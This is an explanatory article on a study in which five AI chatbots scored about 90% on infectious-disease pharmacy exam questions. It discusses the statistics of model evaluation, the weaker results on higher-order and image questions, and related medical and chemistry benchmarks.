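# Five AI chatbots score about 90% on infectious-disease pharmacy exam questions

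## What the study tested and what it found

Five large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, each correctly answered about 90% of 227 pharmacy exam questions on infectious disease. The health news site News-Medical reported the study on 9 November 2026. ChatGPT-4o-mini, from the American company OpenAI, scored highest, at 91.2%. The models did significantly worse on questions about medicinal chemistry and clinical microbiology, questions that required more than recalling a fact, and questions that came with an image. The researchers warned against relying on the models' answers without independently verifying them.

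A week later, Yesil (2026) reported the same figures under a much harsher headline, *AI Models Flunk Complex Pharmacy Exam Questions*, and took the weaker results as evidence of a serious failing. Yesil, a doctor who writes about AI in health care, names only the top-scoring model and leaves out the researchers, the journal, the source of the questions, the test dates, the prompts, the number of runs and all scores by subject or question type. With some background on the models and the exam, readers can still work out some of what the results mean from the totals.

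### Language models and chatbots

A large language model (from here on, a model) is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text. In training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a passage, and a program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct piece more likely next time. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. When a student types in an exam question, the model writes its reply piece by piece, basing each piece on the question and what it has already written. Many models also accept pictures, so a researcher can include a graph or a drawn molecule in a question.

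A chatbot is a product built on a model. ChatGPT is a chatbot, and GPT-4o-mini is one of the models OpenAI has offered through it. The name "ChatGPT-4o-mini" combines the chatbot's name with the model's, which is common in exam studies.

### What a pharmacy student learns about infections

Pharmacy courses cover infections in several subjects, and the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* shows how they connect. It lives harmlessly on many people's skin but can cause anything from a boil to a fatal blood infection. Clinical microbiology is the identification of disease-causing microbes and the drugs that work against them. Laboratory staff recognise *S. aureus* under the microscope as clusters of round cells that hold a purple dye, then grow it alongside various antibiotics to see which ones stop it.

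Students also learn how each drug acts. Penicillin blocks the enzymes that bacteria use to build their cell walls. Medicinal chemistry, the study of how a drug's molecular structure determines what it does in the body, explains why it can do this. Penicillin's effect depends on a ring of four atoms, and many strains of *S. aureus* make an enzyme that breaks this ring open. Chemists responded with methicillin, which has a bulky group of atoms beside the ring that keeps the enzyme away. Some strains have since acquired a different wall-building enzyme that methicillin and most of its relatives bind to poorly.

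Doctors often use vancomycin against a serious infection with such a strain, and the dose matters. The kidneys remove vancomycin from the body, so a patient with weak kidneys generally needs less of it, and too high a dose can harm the kidneys. The choice of treatment also depends on the laboratory result, the site of the infection, the patient's allergies and any other medicines the patient takes.

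Pharmacists can take a certification exam to specialise in infectious diseases. According to the Board of Pharmacy Specialties' *BCIDP 2024 Job Analysis Report* (2024), the board decides what the exam should cover by defining the job's tasks and the knowledge they require, then running a survey and analysing the answers. An exam for practising specialists is probably harder than a quiz in a university course, so a score of 90% would be more impressive on the exam. Yesil describes the 227 items only as infectious disease pharmacy exam questions, so their level is unclear.

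### How a multiple-choice test scores a model

A multiple-choice question offers several possible answers, often four, and asks the candidate to pick the right one. The people who set the exam record the right choices in an answer key. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model's answer matches that key:

accuracy = answers that match the key ÷ questions asked

Some matches come from luck, since blind guessing on four-choice questions gives an expected accuracy of 25%, or about 57 out of 227. If a candidate knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, the expected accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. An accuracy of 90% then corresponds to a *k* of about 87%, so blind guessing would add only about three percentage points. A candidate who can rule out one or two wrong choices gains more from guessing, so the true share of known answers could be somewhat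 lower. A right choice also gets full credit even if the reasoning behind it is wrong.

*Evaluating the Accuracy and Educational Potential of Generative AI Models*, a separate study of pharmacy questions, shows how such a test can be set up. Faculty members wrote 120 questions based on widely used review books, 40 each on biostatistics, calculations and therapeutics (the treatment of disease). Conceptual questions had four answer choices, and calculation questions had a blank to fill in. The researchers put the questions to ChatGPT 3.5 in February 2024, ChatGPT 4o in May and June 2024, and Google's Gemini 2.5 in July and August 2025. They also used the setting that keeps conversations out of OpenAI's training data, so that a newer ChatGPT model would not learn from the earlier tests.

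The same researchers sorted their questions by the kind of thinking each required, using Bloom's taxonomy, a scale that runs from Remember through Understand, Apply, Analyze and Evaluate to Create. Each of their three topics had ten questions at each of the first four levels. A recall question, the lowest level, might ask for the name of the enzyme that breaks open penicillin's ring. A higher-order question, which requires the candidate to apply or analyse knowledge, might describe a patient with a blood infection, poor kidney function and a penicillin allergy, and ask for the best drug and dose.

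Sorting questions by level takes judgement, and schools do not all draw the lines in the same places. *The Use of ChatGPT to Write Assessment Questions* reports that instructors at the South College School of Pharmacy must tag every exam question with one of three levels. The lowest combines knowledge with comprehension, the middle covers application and analysis, and the highest covers evaluation and synthesis. For that study, the course director assigned the levels, and the researchers then had an AI tool, CompetencyGenie, label the same questions on the six-step scale. One teacher could count a question that asks why methicillin resists the enzyme as comprehension, while another could count it as analysis. The size of the gap the November study found between recall and higher-order questions therefore depends partly on where its researchers drew that line.

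### The scores as numbers of questions

ChatGPT-4o-mini, the top-scoring model, answered 207 of the 227 questions correctly (91.2%). A model scoring exactly 90% would have answered about 204 correctly, so ChatGPT-4o-mini led a typical competitor by roughly three questions. That lead is smaller than the margin of error on a single score, which is about four percentage points. ChatGPT-4o-mini is also an older model. *Performance of Cloud-Hosted Large Vision-Language Models on the Japanese National Examination*, a study from September 2026, included it to find out whether "earlier, lower-cost models" were still useful.

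The November study is easy to confuse with an older one of very similar design. *Evaluating AI performance in infectious disease education*, published in 2025, also tested five chatbots (ChatGPT 3.5, Google Bard, Perplexity AI, Microsoft Copilot and Meta AI) on multiple-choice questions about infections. The researchers took 160 questions from a textbook of 20 case studies and submitted identical prompts 24 hours apart to see whether the answers stayed the same. ChatGPT did best there too, but its success rate was only 65.6%. The two studies used different questions, so the gap between 65.6% and 91.2% does not measure progress between the models. Readers also can't use the older study's list of chatbots to identify the four unnamed models in the newer one.

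The models did significantly worse on some subjects, but a statistically significant difference can still be small. The term means only that chance alone would rarely produce the difference. Five models answering 227 questions give 1,135 answers. If half of those were to recall questions and half to higher-order ones, accuracies of 93% and 87%, both good marks to most teachers, would differ significantly by the usual test, at least if each answer counts as an independent observation.

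Scores and question counts for each subject would show how large the drop was. *A comparative study of the performance of different large language models*, which tested five models on the Chinese pharmacist licensing exam, makes this easy to work out. It used all 480 questions from the 2024 exam, 120 in each of four subjects, so a reader can convert any subject score into a number of right answers. Two licensed pharmacists typed in the questions by hand and cross-checked every entry. As a first check on whether the models had seen the exam in training, the researchers sampled 30 questions and found that none of the models could reproduce the original wording.

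### Whether the models "flunked"

Yesil's headline describes the chatbots as flunking "complex" questions, and the commentary adds that performance "dropped sharply" on higher-order questions, microbiology, medicinal chemistry and images. Flunking means scoring below a pass mark, but the commentary gives no pass mark and no score for any of these groups.

The overall result does limit how low those scores can have been. ChatGPT-4o-mini made 20 errors in total, so even if they all fell within one group of *n* questions, its accuracy on that group was at least (*n* − 20)/*n*. The pass mark for comparison here is 60%, the threshold in a Japanese exam for kidney specialists that the November 2026 editorial *Navigating the digital transformation of healthcare learning through generative AI* discusses.

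| Questions in the group | Lowest possible accuracy for ChatGPT-4o-mini | Could it be below 60%? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | Yes |
| 40 | 50% | Yes |
| 50 | 60% | No |
| 100 | 80% | No |
| 150 | 87% | No |

A model with an overall accuracy of 90% would have made about 23 errors, so its dividing line is about 57 questions instead of 50. Both figures are worst cases because they assume the model answered every question outside the group correctly. So if higher-order questions made up at least a quarter of the exam, probably none of the five models failed them by this standard. But if only 20 questions had images, a model could have missed most of them and still scored 90% overall.

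In earlier studies, chatbots clearly failed some exams. University of Arizona Health Sciences reported on a study in which ChatGPT 3.5 took therapeutics exams meant for pharmacy students. It answered 80% of the recall questions correctly, but only 44% of those that required applying knowledge. It got 45% of the questions about patient cases right, compared with 74% of the others. Overall, it answered 51% of the questions correctly, and its composite score was 53, compared with 82 for the students. In the Japanese kidney exam, GPT-4 scored 51.2% and passed only two of the question sets.

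The harsher reading is most plausible for image questions. The editorial also describes a test on the Chinese nursing licensing exam, in which four models each scored above 90% on text questions but only between 48% and 61% on image-based simulation items. All four drops were statistically significant. An overall accuracy of 90% in pharmacy could hide a similar drop if few questions used images. However, the nursing test used different models and different kinds of images, so its figures cannot substitute for the missing pharmacy figures.

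Yesil argues in the commentary that a 10% error rate in a clinical pharmacy would mean wrong doses, missed drug interactions and badly chosen antibiotics. But the share of wrong exam answers does not translate into a rate of harmful advice, because a wrong answer about the shape of a molecule need not affect any prescription, while a single wrong dose can be dangerous. Yesil also calls the findings retrospective and says they "prove" that exam performance is a poor proxy for readiness in practice. Proving that would require comparing the models' exam scores with their work on real cases, and the reported results contain only the scores. Yesil's practical advice is more modest and closer to the researchers' own: models can help students review basic facts, and a person should check their output before it influences treatment.

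## How precise the scores are and whether the ranking means anything

ChatGPT-4o-mini's score of 91.2% would mean 207 right answers out of 227 if the researchers asked each question once, or 621 out of 681 if they asked each question three times and pooled the results. With a single run, each question changes the score by 0.44 percentage points, so the model would have scored 91.6% with one more right answer and 90.7% with one fewer.

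### The margin of error on the top score

A different set of 227 questions on the same topics would probably have given a slightly different score, because it would have included a few more or a few fewer questions that the model gets wrong. A confidence interval is the range of true values reasonably compatible with the measured score, where the true value is the accuracy the model would reach on an unlimited supply of similar questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) explains that "95%" describes the method, meaning that if researchers drew many samples of questions and computed an interval from each, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

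The textbook 95% confidence interval is the measured accuracy *p* plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for *n* questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this method for tests of language models, but Bowyer and colleagues object that its intervals are too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The method also fails when accuracy is near 100%. For example, a model with a perfect score would get an interval of zero width, as if its accuracy were certain.

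One of the methods they recommend instead is the Wilson interval, which pulls the estimate slightly towards 50%. With *z* = 1.96, its limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 207 right answers out of 227, *p* is 0.9119 and the formula becomes (0.9204 ± 0.0378) ÷ 1.0169, which gives an interval from 86.8% to 94.2%. The textbook method gives 87.5% to 94.9%, so the choice of formula matters little for a test of this size. A model with 204 right answers has a Wilson interval from 85.3% to 93.2%, which overlaps most of the leader's interval.

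The interval applies to a particular population of questions. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen set. For the November study, that set would be infectious disease pharmacy questions of the same level and format, with the same mix of subjects, put to the same version of the model with the same prompt. The interval doesn't cover an exam with twice as many image questions, or a conversation about a patient. Teachers also don't draw their questions at random, so the interval is an idealisation even for the next exam in the same course.

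The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. Exam writers often attach several questions to one patient case, and a model that misreads the case may get all of them wrong. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error. If the pharmacy exam relied heavily on shared cases, the range from 86.8% to 94.2% is too narrow.

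### Whether first place could be luck

When two models answered the same questions, comparing them question by question is better than checking whether their intervals overlap. This paired comparison removes the uncertainty they share from the choice of questions, since an unusually hard set lowers both scores. If scores of 207 and 204 came from separate exams, the margin of error on the difference would be about 12 questions. Pairing cuts it to about nine if the models' right and wrong answers have a correlation of 0.5. The three-question lead is still well within that margin.

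McNemar's test is the standard paired test for answers that are either right or wrong. It leaves out every question that both models got right or both got wrong, because those questions don't show which model is more accurate. On each remaining question, exactly one model was right. If the two models are equally accurate, it is equally likely to be either one, like a coin toss. In the exact version of the test, the p-value is the probability that fair coin tosses would give a split at least as lopsided as the observed one. Researchers usually call a difference significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

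A three-question lead gives a p-value of at least 0.25. The p-value is lowest when the leader alone was right on three questions and its rival alone was right on none. If the two models were equally accurate, all three questions would favour the leader with probability 1/8, which is doubled to allow for a lead in either direction. Any other three-question lead involves more disagreements, which raises the p-value.

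| Only the leader right | Only the rival right | Lead | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 0.63 |
| 23 | 20 | 3 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 1 | 6 | 0.070 |
| 15 | 5 | 10 | 0.041 |

A lead of fewer than six questions cannot be statistically significant at the 0.05 level, and a lead of exactly six is significant only if the lower-scoring model got no question right that the leader got wrong. ChatGPT-4o-mini would lead by six or more only over a model with 201 or fewer right answers (88.5%). The exam therefore provides no good evidence that ChatGPT-4o-mini is better than a model that scored 90%.

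First place is even weaker evidence when there are five models, because one of them has to come top or tie for it. If all five had a true accuracy of exactly 90%, each would be expected to get about 204 questions right, give or take four or five. The highest of the five scores would average between 209 and 210 if the models' answers were unrelated, and about 208 if the correlation between models were 0.5. The actual top score was 207, so five equally good models could easily have produced this result.

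Testing every pair of models also raises the risk of a false alarm, because five models form ten pairs and each test at the 0.05 level can produce one. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. Uncorrected tests of the six pairs found at least one "significant" difference in 19% of the simulations. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For ten pairs the threshold becomes 0.005, and a model must lead by at least nine questions to pass it.

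The five models may still differ in how good they are. Assuming a correlation of 0.5, the data are compatible with ChatGPT-4o-mini being anywhere from 2.5 points worse to 5 points better than a rival that scored 90%. A teacher choosing between the models would do better to consider price, privacy or the ability to read images than the ranking.

### Why the study does not have 1,135 independent observations

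The 1,135 answers include five for each question, one from each model. All five models may get a confusingly worded question wrong, and when a question is easy, the researchers learn little more from the fifth right answer than from the first. Miller makes the same point about asking one model a question several times, where treating each answer as a separate question gives the wrong standard error.

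The average score across the five models is as precise as one based on 1,135 ÷ (1 + 4*r*) independent answers, where *r* is the average correlation between two models' results on the same question. That number is 1,135 if the models succeed and fail independently (*r* = 0), about 378 if *r* is 0.5, and 227 if they always succeed and fail together (*r* = 1).

This matters most for comparisons between types of question. In the earlier example of 93% accuracy on recall questions and 87% on higher-order ones, the p-value is below 0.001 if all 1,135 answers are independent. If the chatbots' answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, it rises to about 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. The significant differences the November study reported between subjects and question types may therefore not hold if its tests didn't account for the chatbots answering the same questions.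 Yesil's account does not name the tests.

### A dental exam with suitable tests

Karaaslan, Yilan and Tirimoğulları (2026) use a suitable analysis in *Accuracy of large language models in the Turkish dental specialization examination (DUS)*. In October and November 2025, they gave seven chatbots 1,027 questions from official exams held between 2012 and 2021. They rejected the ordinary chi-square test for comparing the chatbots because it assumes independent observations, but all seven had answered the same questions.

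They began with Cochran's Q test, which extends McNemar's test to more than two models. It checks whether the chatbots' total scores differ by more than they would if chance decided which chatbots got each question right. Questions that all the chatbots got right or all got wrong don't affect the result. The p-value was below 0.001, so the seven chatbots were clearly not all equally accurate.

The researchers then ran exact McNemar tests on all 21 pairs and applied Holm's correction, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with the strictest threshold, 0.05 ÷ 21. The next is compared with 0.05 ÷ 20, and so on until one exceeds its threshold. Fifteen pairs differed significantly. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 92.9% (Wilson interval 91.2% to 94.3%), and its lead of 39 questions over Gemini 2.5 Flash remained significant after the correction.

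The other six pairs were all among four chatbots that scored between 80.4% and 83.3%. GPT-5 in its automatic mode answered 856 questions correctly and Microsoft Copilot 826, but even this 30-question difference was not significant after correction. Karaaslan and colleagues add that a non-significant result does not show that two chatbots perform equally well. Their ranking therefore has a clear first, second and last place, but no clear order among the four chatbots in between. Differences among the five pharmacy models would probably not be significant either, since all five scored about 90% on less than a quarter as many questions.

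### Asking the same questions again

The Turkish researchers asked each question only once, so they could not measure how much a chatbot's answers vary between attempts. Chatbots usually generate text with some randomness, so the same question can get a different answer when it is asked again. The company may also have updated the model in the meantime.

In *When AI models take the exam*, Ros-Arlanzón, Gutarra-Ávila and colleagues (2025) measured this on final exams from four medical courses at Miguel Hernández University in Spain, including one on infectious diseases. In January and February 2025 they gave the exams to OpenAI o1, GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini 1.5 Flash, then repeated them one to seven days later with the same prompt and the same questions in the same order. Every question was in Spanish and had four choices. The models answered every question,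 even though wrong answers lowered the score and the prompt allowed them to leave questions blank.

The researchers measured how closely the two attempts agreed using Gwet's AC1, a statistic that corrects for chance matches. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Across the four courses combined, the values ranged from 0.895 for DeepSeek to 0.985 for o1. The lowest value in any one course was DeepSeek's 0.79 in respiratory medicine.

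| Infectious diseases exam | Score out of 10 | Agreement between attempts (AC1) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 9.88 | 0.98 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 9.75 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 9.63 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9.13 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 8.75 | 0.92 |
| Students, average | 4.28 | – |
| Students, highest | 7.85 | – |

Even the weakest model beat the best student on this exam, the one of the four on which students scored lowest. Over all four courses, the models averaged 8.75 and the students 5.76. The scores deduct a quarter mark for each wrong answer, so they are lower than plain accuracy. Gemini's 8.75 corresponds to 90% of questions answered correctly, and o1's 9.88 to 99%. Despite this gap of nine percentage points, no pair of models differed significantly in infectious diseases. The pair closest to significance was o1 and Gemini (p = 0.074).

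These agreement figures are high, but small changes matter when the models are only a few questions apart. If AC1 measures agreement on which answers were right, a value of 0.92 for a model with 90% accuracy means that about 15 of 227 questions would switch between right and wrong on a second attempt. Most of the switches would cancel out, so the total would typically change by about four questions. At 0.98, about four questions would switch and the total would typically change by two. A three-question lead is therefore about as large as the difference one model could show between Monday and Thursday.

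ChatGPT-4o-mini's own scores have varied by a similar amount. In *Evaluating Source-Based Large Language Models for Preclinical Dermatology Education*, it answered the same 121 dermatology questions three times in December 2024 and got 102, 104 and 104 right. The two-question difference is 1.7 percentage points, slightly more than its lead over a model scoring 90% on the pharmacy exam.

Repeating the exam and averaging the results would reduce this kind of noise, but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions, which in Miller's analysis shrinks only when researchers add questions. Even unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval by only about a fifth at an AC1 of 0.92, and by about a twentieth at 0.98. Researchers mainly need a longer exam to rank models this close together.

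### Errors in the answer key

The answer key can be wrong because an exam writer marked the wrong choice, overlooked a second defensible answer or relied on guidance that has since changed. For example, American guidelines on monitoring vancomycin changed in 2020, so a model that follows the current advice could lose a mark on an older question.

Mistakes in the answer key matter more when a model scores 90% than when it scores 50%. If 3% of the keyed answers were wrong, a model that answered those questions correctly would lose about seven marks. That would be about a third of ChatGPT-4o-mini's 20 recorded errors, but only a small share of the roughly 114 errors a model scoring 50% would have. A model also could not score above 97% unless it gave some of the same wrong answers as the key, which it could do by guessing or by having learned the mistake from the textbook the exam writer used.

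It is unclear how common such errors are in pharmacy exams. Karaaslan and colleagues left out 13 of the 1,040 questions in their original set (1.25%) because the Turkish exam authority had cancelled them. They do not say why the questions were cancelled, and an authority can cancel a question for faults other than a wrong key. At the same rate, about three questions on the pharmacy exam would be cancelled, which is the same number that separates ChatGPT-4o-mini from a model scoring 90%.

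Correcting the answer key can also change the ranking. If the leading model matched a wrong key and its rival answered correctly, the correction takes a mark from the leader and gives one to the rival, which shifts the gap by two. Two such corrections would turn a three-question lead into a one-question deficit. A specialist can look for these cases with little work by rechecking the questions that most of the models got "wrong" in the same way and those on which the top models disagree.

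## Question types on which the models did worse

In the November study, the models did worse on four overlapping groups of questions: medicinal chemistry, clinical microbiology, higher-order questions, and questions with images. The first two groups are defined by subject, the third by the thinking required, and the fourth by format. A higher-order medicinal chemistry question that includes a drawing of an antibiotic therefore belongs to three of the groups.

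### Recall, higher-order and difficult questions

Benjamin Bloom's committee published Bloom's taxonomy in 1956. Its six levels were knowledge, comprehension, application, analysis, synthesis and evaluation. A 2001 revision renamed the levels as verbs and put Create at the top. Higher-order questions are those at the Apply level or above.

A higher-order question is not necessarily difficult, because difficulty is the share of candidates who get a question wrong. Nearly all students could work out how many 250 mg tablets make a 1 g dose, which is an application question, but few could name the year a particular antibiotic reached the market, which takes only memory.

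The level also depends on what the candidate has seen before. A student can answer a case from memory if a lecturer has already worked through it in class. A teacher's label describes the thinking a typical student would need, but a model may do something different because its training text may have included a nearly identical case.

### Three invented questions on cephalosporins

Cephalosporins are related to penicillin and contain the same four-atom ring. These three questions about them are invented examples, not items from the November exam.

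1. Which of these cephalosporins is active against the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*? (a) cefazolin, (b) cephalexin, (c) ceftriaxone, (d) ceftazidime.
2. A 70-year-old man who weighs 72 kg has pneumonia caused by *P. aeruginosa*. The laboratory reports that the strain is susceptible to cefepime. His blood creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove, is steady at 2.8 mg/dL. Which treatment is best? (a) ceftriaxone 2 g once a day, (b) cefepime 2 g every 8 hours, (c) cefepime 2 g once a day, (d) cefazolin 1 g every 12 hours.
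3. The picture shows two cephalosporins, X and Y, without their names. Which one better withstands the bacterial enzymes that break the four-atom ring, and why?

The answer to question 1 is ceftazidime. Textbooks and websites mention this drug together with *Pseudomonas* so often that a model can pick it without intermediate steps.

Question 2 takes at least four steps. The model has to rule out ceftriaxone and cefazolin, which don't work reliably against this bacterium, and then estimate kidney function. The usual formula for men is (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine), which gives 70 × 72 ÷ (72 × 2.8) = 25 millilitres per minute, about a quarter of a healthy young adult's value. The normal cefepime dose for this infection is 2 g every 8 hours, and the American prescribing information reduces it to 2 g once a day at this level of kidney function, so the answer is (c). The full dose in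 (b) could build up in the blood and cause confusion or seizures. Someone who remembers that ceftriaxone usually needs no adjustment for weak kidneys but overlooks the bacterium might choose (a).

A model can be less accurate on questions that require several steps, even if it is good at each step. If it got each of four steps right 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all four right about 81% of the time.

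For question 3, suppose the drawings show cephalothin (X) and cefoxitin (Y), which textbooks usually group with the cephalosporins. The answer is Y because it has a small extra group on the four-atom ring, an oxygen atom with a carbon attached, which shields the ring from many of these enzymes. The model must read both drawings correctly, find the difference that matters and link the extra group to its shielding effect. The molecules also differ at the other end, so a model that misses the extra group may give a plausible explanation based on the wrong difference.

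### Evidence on recall and higher-order questions

In *Evaluating accuracy and reproducibility of large language model performance*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 219 multiple-choice questions about intensive care from two American pharmacy colleges. Of these, 51 tested recall and 168 required students to apply knowledge to simple patient cases. Each model answered the whole set five times. GPT-4 did best, averaging 87% on recall and 67% on application. All five models are now several generations old.

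The 20-point gap has a margin of error of about 12 points because there were so few recall questions, but the other four models also did worse on application. The application questions were only slightly harder for pharmacy students, who had answered 120 of the questions in an earlier course exam and scored 84% on recall and 80% on application. On the same 120 questions, GPT-4 scored 84% and 60%. Yang and colleagues also found that the students and the models often did poorly on different questions.

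Better prompting improved GPT-4's scores, but the gap between recall and application questions stayed at 24 points. Putting five worked examples in the prompt raised recall from 84% to 91% and application from 60% to 67%. Taking the most common answer from five attempts gave 93% and 69%.

In *Evaluating the Accuracy and Educational Potential of Generative AI Models*, the three models together gave 78 correct answers out of 90 at the Remember level (87%), 75 at Understand (83%), 67 at Apply (74%) and 59 at Analyze (66%). Every topic had the same number of questions at each level, so a hard topic can't make one level look worse than another.

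Most of that decline came from one topic.

| Topic | Correct at Remember level | Correct at Analyze level |
|---|---|---|
| Biostatistics | 24 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Calculations | 27 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Therapeutics | 27 of 30 | 22 of 30 |

The models gave 19 fewer correct answers at the highest level, Analyze, than at the lowest, Remember. Calculation questions account for 14 of the 19, and biostatistics questions for none. The calculation questions were also fill-in-the-blank, so a model couldn't find the answer by eliminating choices. The researchers rated 13 of the Analyze answers "partially correct" and did not count them as correct. Giving half a mark for each partially correct answer would shrink the gap between Remember and Analyze from 21 points to 14.

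*A Feasibility Study on the Use of Large Language Models* (Tan, Ng and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from 2024 on 50 pharmacology questions that two pharmacists had reviewed. All four models answered the 11 Remember questions correctly, but on the 13 Analyze questions, ChatGPT-4o got nine right, Claude Sonnet 3.5 eight, Microsoft Copilot seven and Gemini 1.5 six.

The differences between levels were statistically significant for Gemini and Claude but not for the other two. With 13 questions, each answer changes the score by almost eight percentage points. ChatGPT-4o got nine right, with a 95% interval of 42% to 87%. Tan and colleagues also checked the explanations. ChatGPT-4o chose the right option on 42 of 50 questions, but six of those answers had invalid explanations.

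### Whether newer models have a smaller gap

The table compares accuracy at the lowest level with accuracy on application questions (critical care) or Analyze questions (the other two sets).

| Question set | Model | Recall | Higher-order | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical care | GPT-3.5 | 69% | 50% | 19 |
| Critical care | GPT-4 | 87% | 67% | 20 |
| Three pharmacy topics | ChatGPT 3.5 | 77% | 50% | 27 |
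| Three pharmacy topics | ChatGPT 4o | 90% | 73% | 17 |
| Three pharmacy topics | Gemini 2.5 | 93% | 73% | 20 |
| Pharmacology | Gemini 1.5 | 100% | 46% | 54 |
| Pharmacology | ChatGPT-4o | 100% | 69% | 31 |

Only rows from the same question set are comparable. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, accuracy rose by about the same amount on both kinds of question, so the gap stayed about the same. From ChatGPT 3.5 to ChatGPT 4o, the gap fell by ten points, but each level had only 30 questions, and the margin of error on ChatGPT 4o's gap alone is about 19 points. These studies show that newer models do better on higher-order questions, but not that they improve faster on those than on recall questions.

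The gap between recall and higher-order questions must shrink as models approach a perfect score. On an exam with equal numbers of each, a model that scores 90% overall can have a gap of at most 20 points, and one that scores 98% can have a gap of at most four. *Near-Saturation Accuracy and Safety-Driven Refusals of Frontier Generative Artificial Intelligence Models* (2026) reports that by June 2026, frontier models (the most capable available at the time) had come close to a perfect score on the Japanese pharmacist exam, including its image questions. The best current models probably have only a small gap left on exams of that kind.

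### How a model reads a drawn molecule

In a common design, software cuts the picture into small square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The model processes these numbers together with the words of the question. It learned which visual patterns go with which words by training on pictures paired with text. It may never produce a complete list of the atoms and bonds in a drawing.

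Chemists' drawings leave out most of the atoms. A line is a bond, and two parallel lines are a double bond. Each unlabelled corner or line end is a carbon atom. A solid wedge is a bond that points towards the reader, and a dashed wedge is one that points away. Much of the information is therefore in details that may be only a few pixels wide and are easy to lose when software shrinks the picture.

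Small misreadings of a drug's structure can change the answer completely. In penicillins, the four-atom ring shares a side with a five-atom ring, while in cephalosporins the neighbouring ring has six atoms. A model that miscounts that ring by one atom will assign the drug to the wrong family, and the information it gives about that family may be accurate but irrelevant. The six-atom ring also contains a double bond, and moving that bond one place along the ring gives a compound with almost no antibacterial effect.

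A researcher can give the model the molecule as text instead of a picture. The most common notation, SMILES, writes atoms as letters and a double bond as an equals sign, and marks the two atoms that close a ring with the same digit. The four-atom ring of penicillin, without its attachments, is O=C1CCN1. Adding one C gives O=C1CCCN1, a five-atom ring that is much less reactive. The model no longer has to interpret an image, but it still has to count atoms and work out the molecule's shape.

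Older models also did poorly at this. Heidenreich's *A Benchmark Resource for Chemistry-Focused LLM Evaluation* summarises results from ChemBench, a broad test of chemistry knowledge. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024, scored nearly twice as high as the best human expert on a shorter version of the test. But it correctly answered only 22% of the questions that asked how many signals a molecule would produce in nuclear magnetic resonance, a laboratory method for working out structures. The number depends on the molecule's symmetry, which the human experts could see in a drawing but the model had to infer from SMILES, a text notation for molecules.

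Georgia Tech's *AI Falls Short on 'Simple' Chemistry Tasks, New Study Finds* describes similar gaps in GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 on MolLangBench, a test of recognising, editing and generating molecular structures.

### Medical images

Microscope slides and scans pose a different problem from line drawings. In *Performance of multimodal large language models on image‐based surgical anatomy* (2026), Lu, Cheng and Gopalan tested four models on 208 image questions from an Australian medical school. They removed the clinical details from each question so the models couldn't work out the diagnosis from the text. Each model answered every question three times on 16 November 2025 and got credit for it only if all three answers were right.

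ChatGPT-5.1 scored 75.5%, Gemini 2.5 59.6%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 41.8% and Grok-4 34.6%. These scores are lower than ordinary accuracy would be because they required three right answers, but they still differ far more than the scores of the five models in the pharmacy study. A teacher whose course uses many pictures therefore has more reason to care which model students choose.

About half the questions only required recognising a structure or feature, and the rest also required reasoning from it to a diagnosis. The models were more accurate on the recognition questions, and also when they could choose from listed answers. ChatGPT-5.1 correctly answered 68% of the questions without answer choices, which implies about 85% on those with choices. Lu and colleagues cite earlier radiology results in which accuracy ranged from 19.9% on images alone to 80.88% with clinical context and answer choices.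 A good score on an ordinary exam question with a picture may therefore depend heavily on the surrounding text.

### MedChemBench and current models

OpenAI released a harder chemistry test, MedChemBench, on 20 November 2026, eleven days after News-Medical's report on the pharmacy study. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* describes how it tests models on reading molecular structures, interpreting experiments and choosing which compounds to test next. Its 99 problems come from 117 published papers and patents and involve 761 molecular structures, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI's MedChemBench Tests Whether AI Can Really Reason Through Drug Discovery*. Most problems recreate a decision in early drug research. The model receives the biological target, the compounds tried so far and some of the results, and must interpret the evidence or choose the next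 step.

At the highest reasoning setting shared by the eleven tested models, GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5% of the available credit, compared with 83.3% for GPT-6 Astra, 82.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 58.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra earned 95.4% of the credit for molecular structures, but only 50.4% for ranking and selecting compounds and 47.0% for predicting numerical properties.

One chemical structure problem shows how much OpenAI's models have changed. *OpenAI推出MedChemBench基准，评估AI辅助药物研发能力* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that models had to join a central structure to two side groups while keeping a ring of 18 atoms. GPT-6 Astra got this right in all ten attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol failed all ten, building a ring of only 15 atoms. A smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, also failed every time, leaving the molecule in two unconnected pieces.

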